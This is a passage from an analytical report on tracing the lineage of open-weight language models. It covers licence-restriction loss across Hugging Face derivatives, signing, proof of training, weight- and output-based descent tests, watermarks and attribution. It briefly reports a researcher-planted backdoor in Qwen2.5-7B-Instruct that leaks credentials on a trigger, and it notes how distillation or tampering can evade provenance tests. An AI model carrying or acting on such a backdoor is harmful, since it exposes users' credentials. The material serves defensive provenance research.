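A lineage graph combines these declarations. Each model is a point, and an arrow runs from each parent to each model made from it. If a school fine-tunes a Qwen model and a hobbyist compresses the result, the compressed model is two steps from the original Qwen model. A merged model has an arrow from every parent.

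Researchers have to decide what counts as a link between two models. In the annotator instructions for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), using another model's architecture or code was not enough to count as a link. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) combined several kinds of metadata because any single field may give an incomplete record of a model's parents.

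*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what happens to declarations over many steps. In October 2025, the researchers collected data on 2,142,823 public Hugging Face repositories, leaving out those that require permission to access. To find links between models, their software first read the structured fields, then searched the model cards for phrases such as "fine-tuned from" and the repository names for endings that mark common compressed formats. It ignored tables of benchmark scores, which often name models only for comparison, and discarded any name it could not match to a real repository. This produced 1,033,781 links, including some for distillation, which passes on no weights.

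To check the links, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5 identify the parents of models in 417 repositories. After weighting the sample to represent the whole hub, they estimated that 94.2% of the parents their software named matched GPT-5's, and that the software found 93.8% of the parents GPT-5 named. Where GPT-5 found no parent, the software still named one in about three cases out of ten. GPT-5 read the same fields and cards as the software, so the check shows whether the software extracted the declared parents correctly, but not whether the declarations were true.

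### How quickly restrictions disappear from view

Xu and colleagues built the graph to find out what happens to ethical restrictions, such as a developer's ban on using a model for surveillance or malware. When someone fine-tunes a model, most of its abilities carry over with the weights, but the licence terms stay visible only if each person who modifies the model writes them down again.

The researchers' software looked for licences that paired phrases such as "must not" with harmful uses such as phishing. On a test set of 200 licences, it found 81 of the 89 that contained ethical restrictions and wrongly flagged three of the other 111. Licences that only banned commercial use didn't count, so the study provides little evidence about breaches like the translation company's. Xu and colleagues then identified 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions and 133,812 descendants within ten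 steps of them. The descendants make up about 6% of the repositories in the study.

The share of descendants that still displayed a restriction closely followed the curve

retention(*h*) = 0.5^(*h*/1.31)

where *h* is the number of steps from the original. The half-life is 1.31 steps, meaning that the share halves over that distance. The curve gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Put another way, about two in five of the remaining restrictions disappear from view at each step. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all showed large losses, although their curves differed.

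Merging models may add to the loss of ethical restrictions. Xu and colleagues found that modifiers gave the merged model a permissive licence in 4.5% of merges whose parents all had ethical restrictions, and in 6.6% of merges where only some did. The difference is small, and the ages of the repositories may explain part of it.

### How many derivatives an auditor could judge

Retention shows whether a restriction is still visible on a derivative's own page. Xu and colleagues also measured the auditable share, the proportion of derivatives for which the public record is good enough to determine what restrictions apply. They sorted each derivative into one of four classes:

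| Class | What the public record shows | Auditable? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The derivative's own terms are unknown | No |
| Ambiguous | An ancestor's terms are unknown, or merged parents have conflicting terms that the record doesn't resolve | No |
| Inconsistent | The derivative has a permissive licence, but an ancestor's licence requires its restrictions to be passed on | Yes |
| Decidable | None of these problems | Yes |

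The auditable share was 38% at one step. It rose above 50% at times between steps two and four, then fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. The early rise may occur because people prefer to build on well-documented models, so many poorly documented ones have no descendants.

The "governance horizon" in the title is the first step at which the auditable share falls to 20% or less, which is step seven. A threshold of 10% also gives seven steps, 30% gives six, and 40% gives only one. The headline figure of seven therefore makes the public record look better than it is, since 62% of direct derivatives already lack enough public evidence for a decision.

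The auditable share and retention are different measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a modifier takes a model whose licence bans surveillance and publishes a derivative under the MIT licence. If every ancestor's licence is on record, the derivative is auditable, even though its page no longer shows the ban. Another modifier might copy the ban onto a new model's page but start from a derivative whose maker listed no licence. Xu and colleagues would class that model as ambiguous, even though its page shows the ban.

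At the first step, retention is 59% but the auditable share is only 38%, even though a direct derivative that repeats the restriction would normally be auditable. The figures differ partly because the researchers counted them differently. They measured retention across pairs of originals and descendants, so a merged model with several restricted ancestors could appear more than once, but they counted each model only once for the auditable share. The 59% also comes from the fitted curve, not directly from the data.

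A single undocumented ancestor makes every later model in its line unauditable, so longer chains are less likely to pass this measure. If, hypothetically, 80% of modifiers listed their terms and each decided independently, only about 21% of chains (0.8^7) would have a complete record after seven steps.

The class of missing terms also seems too broad. Xu and colleagues include any licence that has no ethical restrictions and isn't on their list of permissive licences. By that definition, a derivative with a clear non-commercial licence would count as having missing terms.

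### Comparison with Python packages

Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, a public index of software packages for the programming language Python, to find out whether open ecosystems in general lose such information. If a package depends on another, its author declares this in a file that installation software reads. The author has a practical reason to get the entry right, because the package may not work otherwise. An inaccurate base-model field on Hugging Face, however, doesn't stop a model from running.

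The researchers scored each licence from 0 for permissive terms to 1 for the strictest licences, such as the GPL, which requires people who distribute modified versions to keep the same terms. When the original package had a GPL-type licence, the average score fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two. It stayed between about 0.30 and 0.42 up to step five and was higher at step six, but only 80 packages were that far from an original.

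Xu and colleagues conclude that the collapse on Hugging Face comes from the way people reuse weights and is not an inevitable result of openness. That is plausible, but their comparison with software is loose. For software, they measured how strict the licences were, not whether an auditor could determine the terms. They also left out packages without a recognisable licence, although missing terms are the most common problem in the deeper generations of models. The losses over the first two steps are similar for software and models. The main difference is that the software scores then levelled off, while visible restrictions on models kept disappearing.

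### Simulated remedies

Xu and colleagues simulated what would happen if the hub filled in some of the unknown terms. Under a rule of inherited terms, a model without known terms receives the strictest of its ancestors' terms. A variant that fills in terms only when the ancestors agree gave almost the same results. Under mandatory declaration, the model also inherits terms if any ancestor has them, and otherwise the hub assigns restrictive ones. The table gives the average horizon, in steps, when a rule covers different shares of the models with unknown terms.

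| Share covered | Inherited terms | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Inheritance helps so little at moderate coverage because many undocumented models have no documented ancestor to inherit from. Mandatory declaration deals with these cases. At 75% coverage, however, the horizon under mandatory declaration varied widely around its average, from eight steps to more than 30, depending on which models the simulation happened to cover.

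The simulation also treats complete records as successes, whether or not they are correct. If the hub labels a model as restricted because nobody knows its terms, Xu and colleagues count the gap as resolved, even if the original developer would have allowed any use. A legal duty to declare would have the same problem, because a modifier who doesn't know a model's history can only guess. Still, the researchers expect mandatory declaration to resolve many cases in the first few steps, where most of the models are, and this matters more than whether the horizon is at step nine or step 20.

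### Losing a licence notice without losing the model

Xu and colleagues could tell that a derivative was seven steps from its original only because the public record connected them. At that distance, 91% of the models were unauditable, but all of them still had a traceable line of descent. A developer could therefore use the record to find whom to warn about an inherited fault, even where licence notices had been lost.

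The study therefore supports the claim that many modifiers leave a public record (4a), and it is evidence against the expectation that a licence will stay attached to the weights. It also supports NTIA's exception for publicly uploaded models, since Xu and colleagues could collect more than a million links.

The graph can't show how many links are missing. If someone who modifies a model doesn't mention the parent anywhere, the derivative looks like an original, and its descendants appear to belong to a separate family. The study also covers only one website in one month, and the repositories it left out may include some whose developers cared enough about restrictions to control access.

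Xu and colleagues stress that legal terms may still apply after they disappear from the public record, and that terms still on display may be unenforceable. Copyright may not protect model weights at all. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data", with no copyrightable works in it. If he is right, some of the missing restrictions in Xu and colleagues' study may have had less legal force than their wording suggests.

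### Signed files

Cryptographic signing gives stronger evidence than a model card, but only about whether a file is exactly the one the developer signed. The developer's software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then use the developer's public key to check a downloaded file against the signature.

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA on 16 October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the companies advise businesses to "establish provenance before behavior" by checking a model's signature before testing what it does, and to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk.

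A test of behaviour can easily miss a backdoor. Help Net Security reports that researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public data set and a rented processor. Running in a coding tool, the model disclosed a project's login credentials when the trigger appeared. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have noticed nothing, but checking the model against a signature on Alibaba's original file would have shown at once that it had been changed.

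A signature check would also have failed for a harmless compressed version. Signing proves that a file is the published one, but it gives no information about an altered copy, such as who altered it, how, or which model it came from. People who modify a model can sign their own version, which shows that the file came from whoever holds the key, but they can still name the wrong parent on the model card. A valid signature also doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer signed it.

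So signing helps a company know what it has downloaded, but it doesn't help a developer find out where a released model has gone. The guidance's most relevant advice for that is to watch for new variants of a model and for changes to the repositories that distribute it, but this works only for published variants.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that in December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools developed with Microsoft and others to find weaknesses in models and measure the effect of fixes. These tools may help operators choose safer models, but by the companies' own reasoning, even a very thorough test of a model's behaviour does not establish which model it is.

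### Proof of training

A signature can't show how a developer made a model, but a proof of training is meant to. Roughly, the developer commits to the training data and procedure before training, by publishing codes that would expose any later change to them. After training, the developer provides a mathematical proof that applying this procedure to this data produced the published weights. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the data.

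Casper and colleagues give the example of a developer who proves that it excluded a certain kind of harmful material from its training data. Such a proof could help settle the disputed results on data filtering. Someone who modifies a model could in principle use the same technique to prove that the new version came from a named parent model by a stated process.

For large models, the proof requires a prohibitive amount of computation. It has to account for the calculations of the training run, and producing it takes far more work than the training did. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Training a model with 10 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10^23 operations, not counting the proof.

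Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens would take a millionth as many. Proving that step alone might be enough to establish lineage, so proofs of modification could become practical well before proofs of complete training runs. Even then, somebody would have to issue, store and check the certificates, and each new modification would need a new proof. Casper and colleagues add that current methods mostly verify simple properties, such as whether particular data was included, and that many safety techniques are hard to define precisely enough to prove. They expect proof of training to be useful for safety only in niche applications, at best.

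Developers seem slow to adopt provenance methods of any kind. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in ten technical reports, and those reports don't mention provenance methods either.

### Private modifications and false declarations

All these records depend on someone choosing to create them. If the poison-control centre fine-tunes a model on its own machine and keeps the result there, no page, licence field or signature will show that the derivative exists. The hub may have counted the download of the original, but it cannot track what the centre did with the model afterwards.

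Nobody knows how many private derivatives there are. The million links on Hugging Face could represent most modifications or a small share of them, and collecting more public data won't show which. Private modifiers probably also differ from public ones, since they include companies with confidential data and people with something to hide. Patterns in the public graph may therefore not apply to them.

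False declarations are harder to spot than missing ones. A modifier can present a derivative as an original model, name the wrong parent or list a licence that the parent's terms don't allow. Xu and colleagues' software accepted the structured fields without further checks, so it would have added a false entry to the graph. The comparison with GPT-5 would probably not have revealed the error, because GPT-5 would have relied on the same entry.

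Cisco (2026), which sells security products, points out that knowing who released a model does not necessarily reveal everything it was made from. It suggests that buyers ask for a "model bill of materials", a list of a model's components, and combine it with technical checks. Some of those checks can identify which earlier model a model was built from, even if nobody declared it, but only if the tester has the model's weights or can obtain its outputs.

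## How descent can be inferred from the models themselves

If a modifier names the wrong parent, or none, an investigator can compare the model directly with its possible parents. The claim that derivatives retain traces of their origin (4b) depends on how developers train models.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Before training, the developer's software fills the weights with random numbers. Training then adjusts these numbers over trillions of tokens, but each weight's final value still depends on its starting value. If two developers use the same architecture and data but start from different random numbers, their models may behave similarly but have very different weights.

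Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit computes one number from the layer's input. The units have no natural order. If one of them comes to respond mainly to dates, chance decides whether it is unit 12 or unit 9,000. Another model may also develop a unit for dates, but almost certainly in a different position. (Real units are rarely this tidy and often respond to several unrelated things.)

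Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only a little, so the units keep their positions. The engineers at the poison-control centre would have left nearly all of this pattern intact when they trained away their model's refusals.

The pattern also survives much heavier training. Llemma, a mathematics model, is Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the amount Meta used to train Llama 2. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) still linked the two without difficulty.

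### Comparing the weights

Zhu and colleagues ask how surprising the similarity between two models would be if they had started from separate random weights. For models with the same architecture, one version of their test works like this:

1. Take a layer from each model and pair every hidden unit in one with a unit in the other, so that the paired units' weights are as similar as possible overall.
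2. Measure how closely the pairing follows the units' positions, with unit 1 paired with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.
3. Calculate the p-value, the probability of agreement at least this close if the models were independent.
4. Repeat this for the other layers and combine the results.

If the models are independent, every order of the pairs is equally likely. With only ten units, the chance that all ten would match by position is 1 in 3.6 million (10!), and Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units in each of these layers. The calculation requires no knowledge of the training data. It stays valid however the owner of an unrelated model trained it, which also protects that owner from a false accusation.

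Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-weight version of Llama, which form 210 pairs. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The p-values for these pairs were below about 10^−308, the limit of the computer's standard number format, while unrelated pairs had unremarkable values such as 0.25 or 0.64.

Outputs were a much poorer guide to descent in the same experiment. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the models' next-token predictions differed, and found that CodeLlama was further from Llama 2, its ancestor, than two independently trained models were. Training CodeLlama for programming had changed its behaviour, but its origin was still clear from its weights.

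The researchers also tested a case where false matches seemed most likely. They trained two models with the same architecture, method and data, changing only the initial weights and data order. The test didn't falsely match the two models at any of the four points checked in training, up to 18 billion tokens.

This version requires the two models to have the same architecture and their units to be in the original order. A more flexible version pairs the two models' units twice, each time using a different set of numbers that the layer computes, and checks whether the pairings agree. In related models they agree even if the units are in a different order. The flexible version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models looked like ordinary p-values. It can also show which parts of a model came from another. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B,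 and Zhu and colleagues worked out which of the larger model's 32 blocks of layers Meta had probably kept.

A tiny p-value shows that two models have a common origin, but not whether one descends from the other or both descend from a third. The test also counts a distilled model as independent of its teacher, since distillation copies no weights. An investigator needs the weights of both models, and someone who sells access to a model has no reason to hand them over.

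### Comparing the outputs

The translation company in the earlier example offers its model only through a website, so an outsider would need a black-box test. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes one that needs only the first token of each answer. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and a possible parent, then calculates how often their first tokens match. The prompts avoid familiar phrases such as "To be or not to", which most models would complete the same way.

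No fixed rate of agreement proves descent, because unrelated models also agree some of the time. The tester therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with each of a set of control models known not to be its ancestors. Suppose the suspect matches the possible parent on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts and each control on at most 1,100. That gap is far too large to be an accident of which prompts the tester chose. The tester infers descent only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent more often than with every control, and each difference is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

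With 3,000 prompts per model, Nikolić and colleagues achieved 90–95% precision (the share of reported relationships that were real) and 80–90% recall (the share of real relationships that the test found). They used more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion weights, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the test works on models as large as GLM-5.3.

On the benchmark of smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With more data, the test also detects weaker similarities, some of which come from similar training data rather than descent. Better statistics can't correct these errors, because the similarities are real.

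The choice of controls matters even more. With four randomly chosen controls, precision was 55% on the benchmark of larger, general-purpose models and below 10% on the other, which included specialised models for fields such as medicine and programming. If the controls for a medical model are all general chatbots, any other medical model may look like its parent. A tester who knows the field can choose better controls than a random draw would, but an opponent in a dispute could reasonably ask how the tester chose them.

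*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different trace, the order of a model's training data. Models tend to remember text from late in training better than text from early on. The title refers to a palimpsest, a manuscript in which older text remains faintly legible beneath newer writing. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an independent model's behaviour should not correlate with that order. A correlation in the suspect model is therefore evidence of descent, and the tester can calculate exact p-values without any control models.

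This method can also test whether a text came from the developer's model or a derivative of it, even if nobody can query the model that wrote it. An investigator who has only a fraudulent e-mail is in this position, but one e-mail is unlikely to be enough. Kuditipudi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests require either many tokens from the suspect model or retraining a collection of models.

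The tester also needs the order of the training data, which most developers keep private. A developer can run the test internally, but others then have to trust the result it reports. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles. *Stemma* (2026), a more recent black-box method, needs no training data. It constructs its queries using the known model's exact next-token probabilities and needs only text from the suspect. It assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to recognise those queries or alter its answers.

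### Which model came first

Agreement between two models' outputs and distance between their weights are both symmetric measures, so neither can show which of two related models is the parent. This matters when two companies accuse each other of copying, or when a fault appears halfway down a line of models and someone has to work out which models inherited it.

In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) infer the direction of descent using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose that parent *p* has two children, *i* and *j*. Fine-tuning added an update *u*ᵢ to the parent's weights to produce *i*, and *u*ⱼ to produce *j*. Each update is a long list of numbers, so we can think of it as an arrow with a length and a direction.

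The test compares directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Starting from the parent, the arrows to the children are simply *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ. Starting from child *i*, the arrow to the parent is −*u*ᵢ and the arrow to the other child is *u*ⱼ − *u*ᵢ. Both of these contain −*u*ᵢ, because both routes first undo the child's own fine-tuning, so they usually point in partly the same direction. In symbols:

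cosine measured from the parent = *ρ*

cosine measured from child *i* = (*λ* − *ρ*) / √(*λ*² + 1 − 2*λρ*)

Here *ρ* is the cosine between the two updates, and *λ* is the length of *u*ᵢ divided by the length of *u*ⱼ. The tester decides which of two models is the parent by measuring the cosine from each and picking the model with the lower value. This rule is correct when *ρ* < *λ*/2.

| Updates | *λ* | *ρ* | Cosine from parent | Cosine from child | Model the rule picks as parent |
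|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, equal in size | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | The parent |
| Similar, equal in size | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.45 | The child |
| Slightly similar, child's much smaller | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | The child |

One error in the table could arise if two people fine-tuned the same model on the same popular data, since their updates might be similar. The other, in the last row, could arise if the tester compares a lightly adjusted model with a heavily retrained witness, where even a slight similarity is enough to reverse the answer.

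Such cases were rare among the 176 language models that Li and colleagues examined, which came from 16 families with one base model each. On average, the cosine was 0.023 when measured from the parent and 0.553 when measured from the child. With a single witness, the rule chose the right parent in 95.3% of decisions, compared with 74–77% for two earlier methods that use no witness. Averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%.

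The experiment took its true answers from metadata that uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, so the 95.3% measures how often the method agreed with self-reported parents, the kind of claim it is meant to check. Random mistakes in the metadata would probably have lowered the score. The choice of models may have raised it, because the researchers collected popular models with a declared parent, and people who document their models may also modify them in more conventional ways.

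Li and colleagues also tested five chains they had made themselves, so they knew the true order. For each chain, they fine-tuned a base model on three data sets in turn. Given the base model, a related method ordered the three derivatives correctly in all five chains. Random guessing would do this about once in 7,800 attempts (6^5). This is good evidence that the signal is real, although five short chains from one team are a small sample of the ways people modify models.

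The 95.3% figure also applies only when the tester already knows that one of the two models is the parent of the other. When the researchers had to tell parent-child pairs from sibling pairs, balanced accuracy fell to 82.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. In practice, the tester would often have to make this distinction first.

### Rebuilding a family tree

Rebuilding a whole tree means finding a parent for every model except the original. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) link models with similar weights and use the number of extreme weights to decide which model in each pair is the parent. An algorithm then finds the tree that fits these measurements best.

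They applied the method to five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose model cards describe how the versions are related. The reconstructed tree had one wrong link, which showed version 1.4 as a descendant of version 1.3, although the two are siblings. However, the researchers had to reverse their usual rule for the direction of descent, because the later versions were more general rather than specialised. Someone unfamiliar with the models' history might not have known to do that. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to their language models, it identified the original in only 18.8% of families. Their own method found at least 15 of the 16 originals.

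A researcher without the weights can look for traces of the fine-tuning data instead. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026), the tester gives each model a question with its answer and records the probability the model assigns to that answer. Fine-tuning on a set of examples raises the probability of their answers, and later derivatives tend to keep part of the increase.

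Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on medical questions and then fine-tunes the result on legal ones. The final model assigns higher probability than the base to both the medical and the legal answers, but it improves on the medical model only on the legal answers. This suggests that a single fine-tuning step separates it from the medical model, which is therefore more likely than the base to be its parent. The comparison also gives the direction of descent, because going from the final model to the medical one would mean losing the legal skill.

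Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 trees they built from three base models and seven tasks. When they used the actual fine-tuning examples as test questions, the method found the right parent for 74% of models. Most of the trees had seven models, and guessing would find about 17% of the parents in a tree that size. The method would get one or two of the six links in such a tree wrong on average.

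The method would be harder to apply on a hub than to these trees. It assumes that the tester has every model in the tree and knows all the fine-tuning tasks, and it doesn't allow for merged models. Ogawa and colleagues also kept the training settings the same throughout each tree, which independent modifiers would not do. The experiment shows that outputs contain information about the order of modifications, but the method is far from able to sort thousands of models from unrelated developers.

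How much a wrong link matters depends on what the family tree is used for. If a fault was already in the original model, the developer needs to warn everyone who uses a descendant, and knowing which models belong to the family is enough. If someone introduced a backdoor at the third step, a warning based on a tree with wrong links would go to the wrong people.

A person can also falsely claim that somebody else's model is derived from their own. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate problem. The claimant might present a copy of the model's real grandparent as its parent, and an ordinary test of relatedness would support the claim because the two models are related. Shang and colleagues therefore check whether the change in weights between the models fits the change in their knowledge.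 Their procedure relies on a trusted authority that can inspect both models and obtain records of their training.

### False alarms on a large hub

A test may work well on a few hundred models but badly on a whole hub. Li and colleagues ran Nikolić and colleagues' black-box test on their 176 models, comparing each derivative with its own family's original and with unrelated originals.

| | Test reported descent | Test did not report descent |
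|---|---|---|
| 160 related pairs | 146 | 14 |
| 2,400 unrelated pairs | 1 | 2,399 |

Recall is 91.25% (146/160) and precision is 99.32% (146/147). The false-alarm rate is about 0.04%, from one false alarm in 2,400 unrelated pairs.

Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous fault in a model and wants to find its derivatives among the 2.14 million Hugging Face repositories that Xu and colleagues studied. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 2,400, the test would wrongly flag about 890 repositories. If the model has 1,000 true derivatives there, the test would also flag about 910 of them, so about half of the roughly 1,800 flagged repositories would be false alarms.

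The test would be no less accurate than before. In the experiment, one pair in 16 was related, but on the hub only about one repository in 2,100 would be a derivative of the faulty model. Each unrelated repository is very unlikely to trigger an alarm, but there are so many that together they would trigger almost as many alarms as the derivatives.

A rate based on one event is also very uncertain. If the 2,400 comparisons had been independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate would run from about 0.001% to 0.23%. On the hub, that would mean between about 20 and 5,000 false alarms, or roughly 2% to 85% of all alarms. The true uncertainty is greater. The researchers used the same derivatives and originals many times, so the comparisons were not independent, and a hub contains much more varied models than the experiment did.

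This problem mostly affects searches without a particular suspect. If an investigator already thought there was a 50% chance that the translation company was using a certain model, a positive result at the same rates would be wrong only about once in 2,200 cases. Even at the upper end of the interval, it would be wrong about once in 400.

On a hub, anyone can download the weights, so the developer can also check the flagged models directly. A white-box test on 1,800 flagged models would remove most of the false alarms, but it would not recover the roughly 90 derivatives that the black-box test missed. The developer could instead start with the white-box test. At a p-value threshold of one in a billion, 2.14 million comparisons would produce about 0.002 false alarms on average, as long as the test's assumptions hold. The obstacle would then be obtaining and comparing so many models.

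### Marks placed before release

The tests so far use traces that training leaves by accident, but a developer can also add a watermark before release. Some watermarks identify the model, for example through an unusual answer to a secret prompt or a faint pattern in the weights. Others identify the text a model writes.

A common type of text watermark uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each token and makes the model slightly favour one half, which a reader without the key would not notice. Ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 from the favoured halves. If a text contains 140, more than five standard deviations above that, whoever holds the key can be confident that it carries the watermark.

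Companies usually add such a watermark in the software that picks each token. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can replace that software, so the developer has to train the preference into the model instead. Later changes to the weights can weaken the watermark, as they can a trained refusal.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen et al., 2025) tested how well such watermarks survive quantization, pruning, merging and fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues cite its results as evidence that current watermarks can become undetectable after these modifications. A hobbyist who shrinks a model to fit on a laptop could therefore remove its watermark by accident. This is a more serious weakness than vulnerability to attack, because it affects people who aren't trying to hide a model's origin.

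Researchers have since tried to make watermarks survive particular modifications. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents what its authors call the first open-model watermark designed to survive merging. Earlier studies had merged a watermarked model only with its own unmarked base. The new tests also used several fine-tuned models, repeated merges and three merging algorithms. Merging with the unmarked base proved a good approximation of the worst case, so future researchers can test durability against merging more quickly. A watermark that survives merging may still not survive later changes to the model, however. Casper and colleagues note that the field has no standard benchmark for realistic combinations of modifications, such as quantization followed by fine-tuning.

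A model that many contributors modify in turn could carry a mark from each of them. In *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, June 2026), each contributor has a secret key that selects groups of weights and assigns a plus or minus sign to every weight in a group. For each group, the contributor adds up the weights with those signs and adjusts the weights slightly until the total is clearly positive or clearly negative, which records one bit of the mark. Later fine-tuning changes the individual weights, but many of the changes cancel out in the total. Another contributor's key selects different groups and signs, so the marks should interfere little with each other.

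Contributors can check for their mark using only the final model and their own key. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier marks remained readable after several rounds of fine-tuning and new marks, and that the marks also withstood quantization and pruning. They did not try to recover the order in which people added the marks or the shape of the family tree, so in a chain of seven modifiers, the method could confirm that a particular company had contributed, but not whether it came second or fifth. A modifier who doesn't want to be identified can leave out their own mark.

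Unlike accidental traces, deliberate marks can distinguish copies that are otherwise identical. In a staged release, a developer could put a different mark in each tester's copy and, if the weights leaked, find out whose copy it was. But a developer can't add a mark to copies that people have already downloaded, so for those models only the traces from training are available.

### Merging, distillation, scale and concealment

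Merged models don't fit into a family tree, because they have more than one parent. Li and colleagues merged pairs of models from the same family and found that their method usually identified the result as a descendant of the common original. The method doesn't identify which two models were merged, and they make no claims about merges across families. Casper and colleagues consider measuring each parent's contribution an open problem. Someone who mixes a small share of a restricted model into an unrestricted one may have used the restricted model in every sense relevant to its licence while leaving only a weak trace.

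A distilled model has no inherited weights to find. A black-box test may detect that two models give similar answers, but it can't easily show whether one learned from the other or both learned from similar data. Casper and colleagues think the method based on the order of training data could help trace models across different architectures. For now, distilling a model evades the most reliable tests, although it takes more work than fine-tuning.

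Scale would remain a problem even with a perfect test. Comparing one pair of models takes little compute, but 2.14 million repositories form about 2.3 trillion pairs, and people may upload thousands of new models a day. Casper and colleagues conclude that tracing descent across an entire hub isn't feasible with current methods and infrastructure. A hub could reduce the work by comparing each new upload only with well-known originals of the same architecture, though this would identify the model's family and not its exact parent.

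Most of the accuracy figures come from models whose makers weren't trying to hide anything. Nikolić and colleagues leave people who adapt their modifications to the test for future work, and Li and colleagues say they did not test deliberate tampering. Zhu and colleagues went further and rebuilt individual layers of a model from scratch, one at a time, and their flexible test still recognised the model's origin. But they point out that nobody can list every change that would disguise a model's weights while preserving its behaviour. A negative result is therefore much weaker evidence than a positive one.

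Better tests of descent would help most against a company that presents someone else's model as its own, because the company has to give customers access to the model. They would hardly help against someone who uses a model privately to do harm, because investigators can't get either the weights or the outputs.

AISI accepts that people can get round these techniques with some effort, but thinks they could still be useful, as fingerprints are to the police. Burglars can wear gloves, but many don't bother or make a mistake. The comparison seems fair for models that investigators can examine. It also suggests that a match can be evidence of descent, but that the lack of one doesn't rule descent out. Just as police need a collection of prints to search, investigators would need a collection of models to compare against. AISI thinks the main barrier to using model forensics will probably be building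 the techniques into the platforms that distribute models.

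## From identifying a model to identifying who is responsible

A provenance test compares models, but someone investigating a fraud or a break-in usually wants to find a person. People use "attribution" for both, and for two other findings, and evidence that establishes one of the four is often useless for establishing the others.

### Four findings under one name

Suppose a company loses money to a fraudster who used a language model to write convincing e-mails. An investigator could try to establish any of the following:

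| Finding | Evidence needed | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Which base model the system descends from | The weights, or enough outputs | Anyone who holds or can query the model |
| Who modified it | Upload and account records | The model hub, if the modifier published |
| Who operated it | Network traces, server and payment records | Internet and cloud companies, banks |
| Who answers for the harm | Facts about what each party did and knew, and the law | A court or regulator |

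Each of these can succeed while the next fails. Say the investigator obtains a copy of the model, and a white-box test shows that it descends from Qwen. Anyone could have made it, because anyone can download Qwen. If the file matches a derivative on a model hub, the hub's records lead to an account, but somebody may have opened it with a throwaway e-mail address. Even if the account belongs to a student who gave her real name, a thousand other people may have downloaded her model. Payment records might identify a company that ran it on a rented server. That company may have had hundreds of customers, and a court would have to decide whether it should have noticed what one of them was doing.

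Investigators may find the person responsible before they identify the model. A bank may trace the stolen money to an account, and the police may arrest its owner, without anybody learning which model wrote the e-mails. A court trying the fraudster has little reason to care which model it was. The base model matters more in deciding whether its developer should have released it, or whether other people who run the same model need a warning.

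### Llama3-V and the bamboo characters

In 2024 a small team that included two Stanford undergraduates published Llama3-V, a model that interprets images. The Hugging Face user pzc163 (2024) accused the team of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The two models had the same structure and configuration file, with different variable names. They also shared a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, including special tokens that the MiniCPM developers had just defined. The Llama3-V team replied that they had taken the tokenizer from an older MiniCPM model, but that model's tokenizer file was different.

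The MiniCPM team then ran its own tests. Llama3-V's weights worked in MiniCPM's code once the team had renamed the parameters. Llama3-V could also read the Tsinghua bamboo characters, a rare script from China's Warring States period (475–221 BC). The MiniCPM developers had trained their model on the characters using scans they had annotated themselves and never published.

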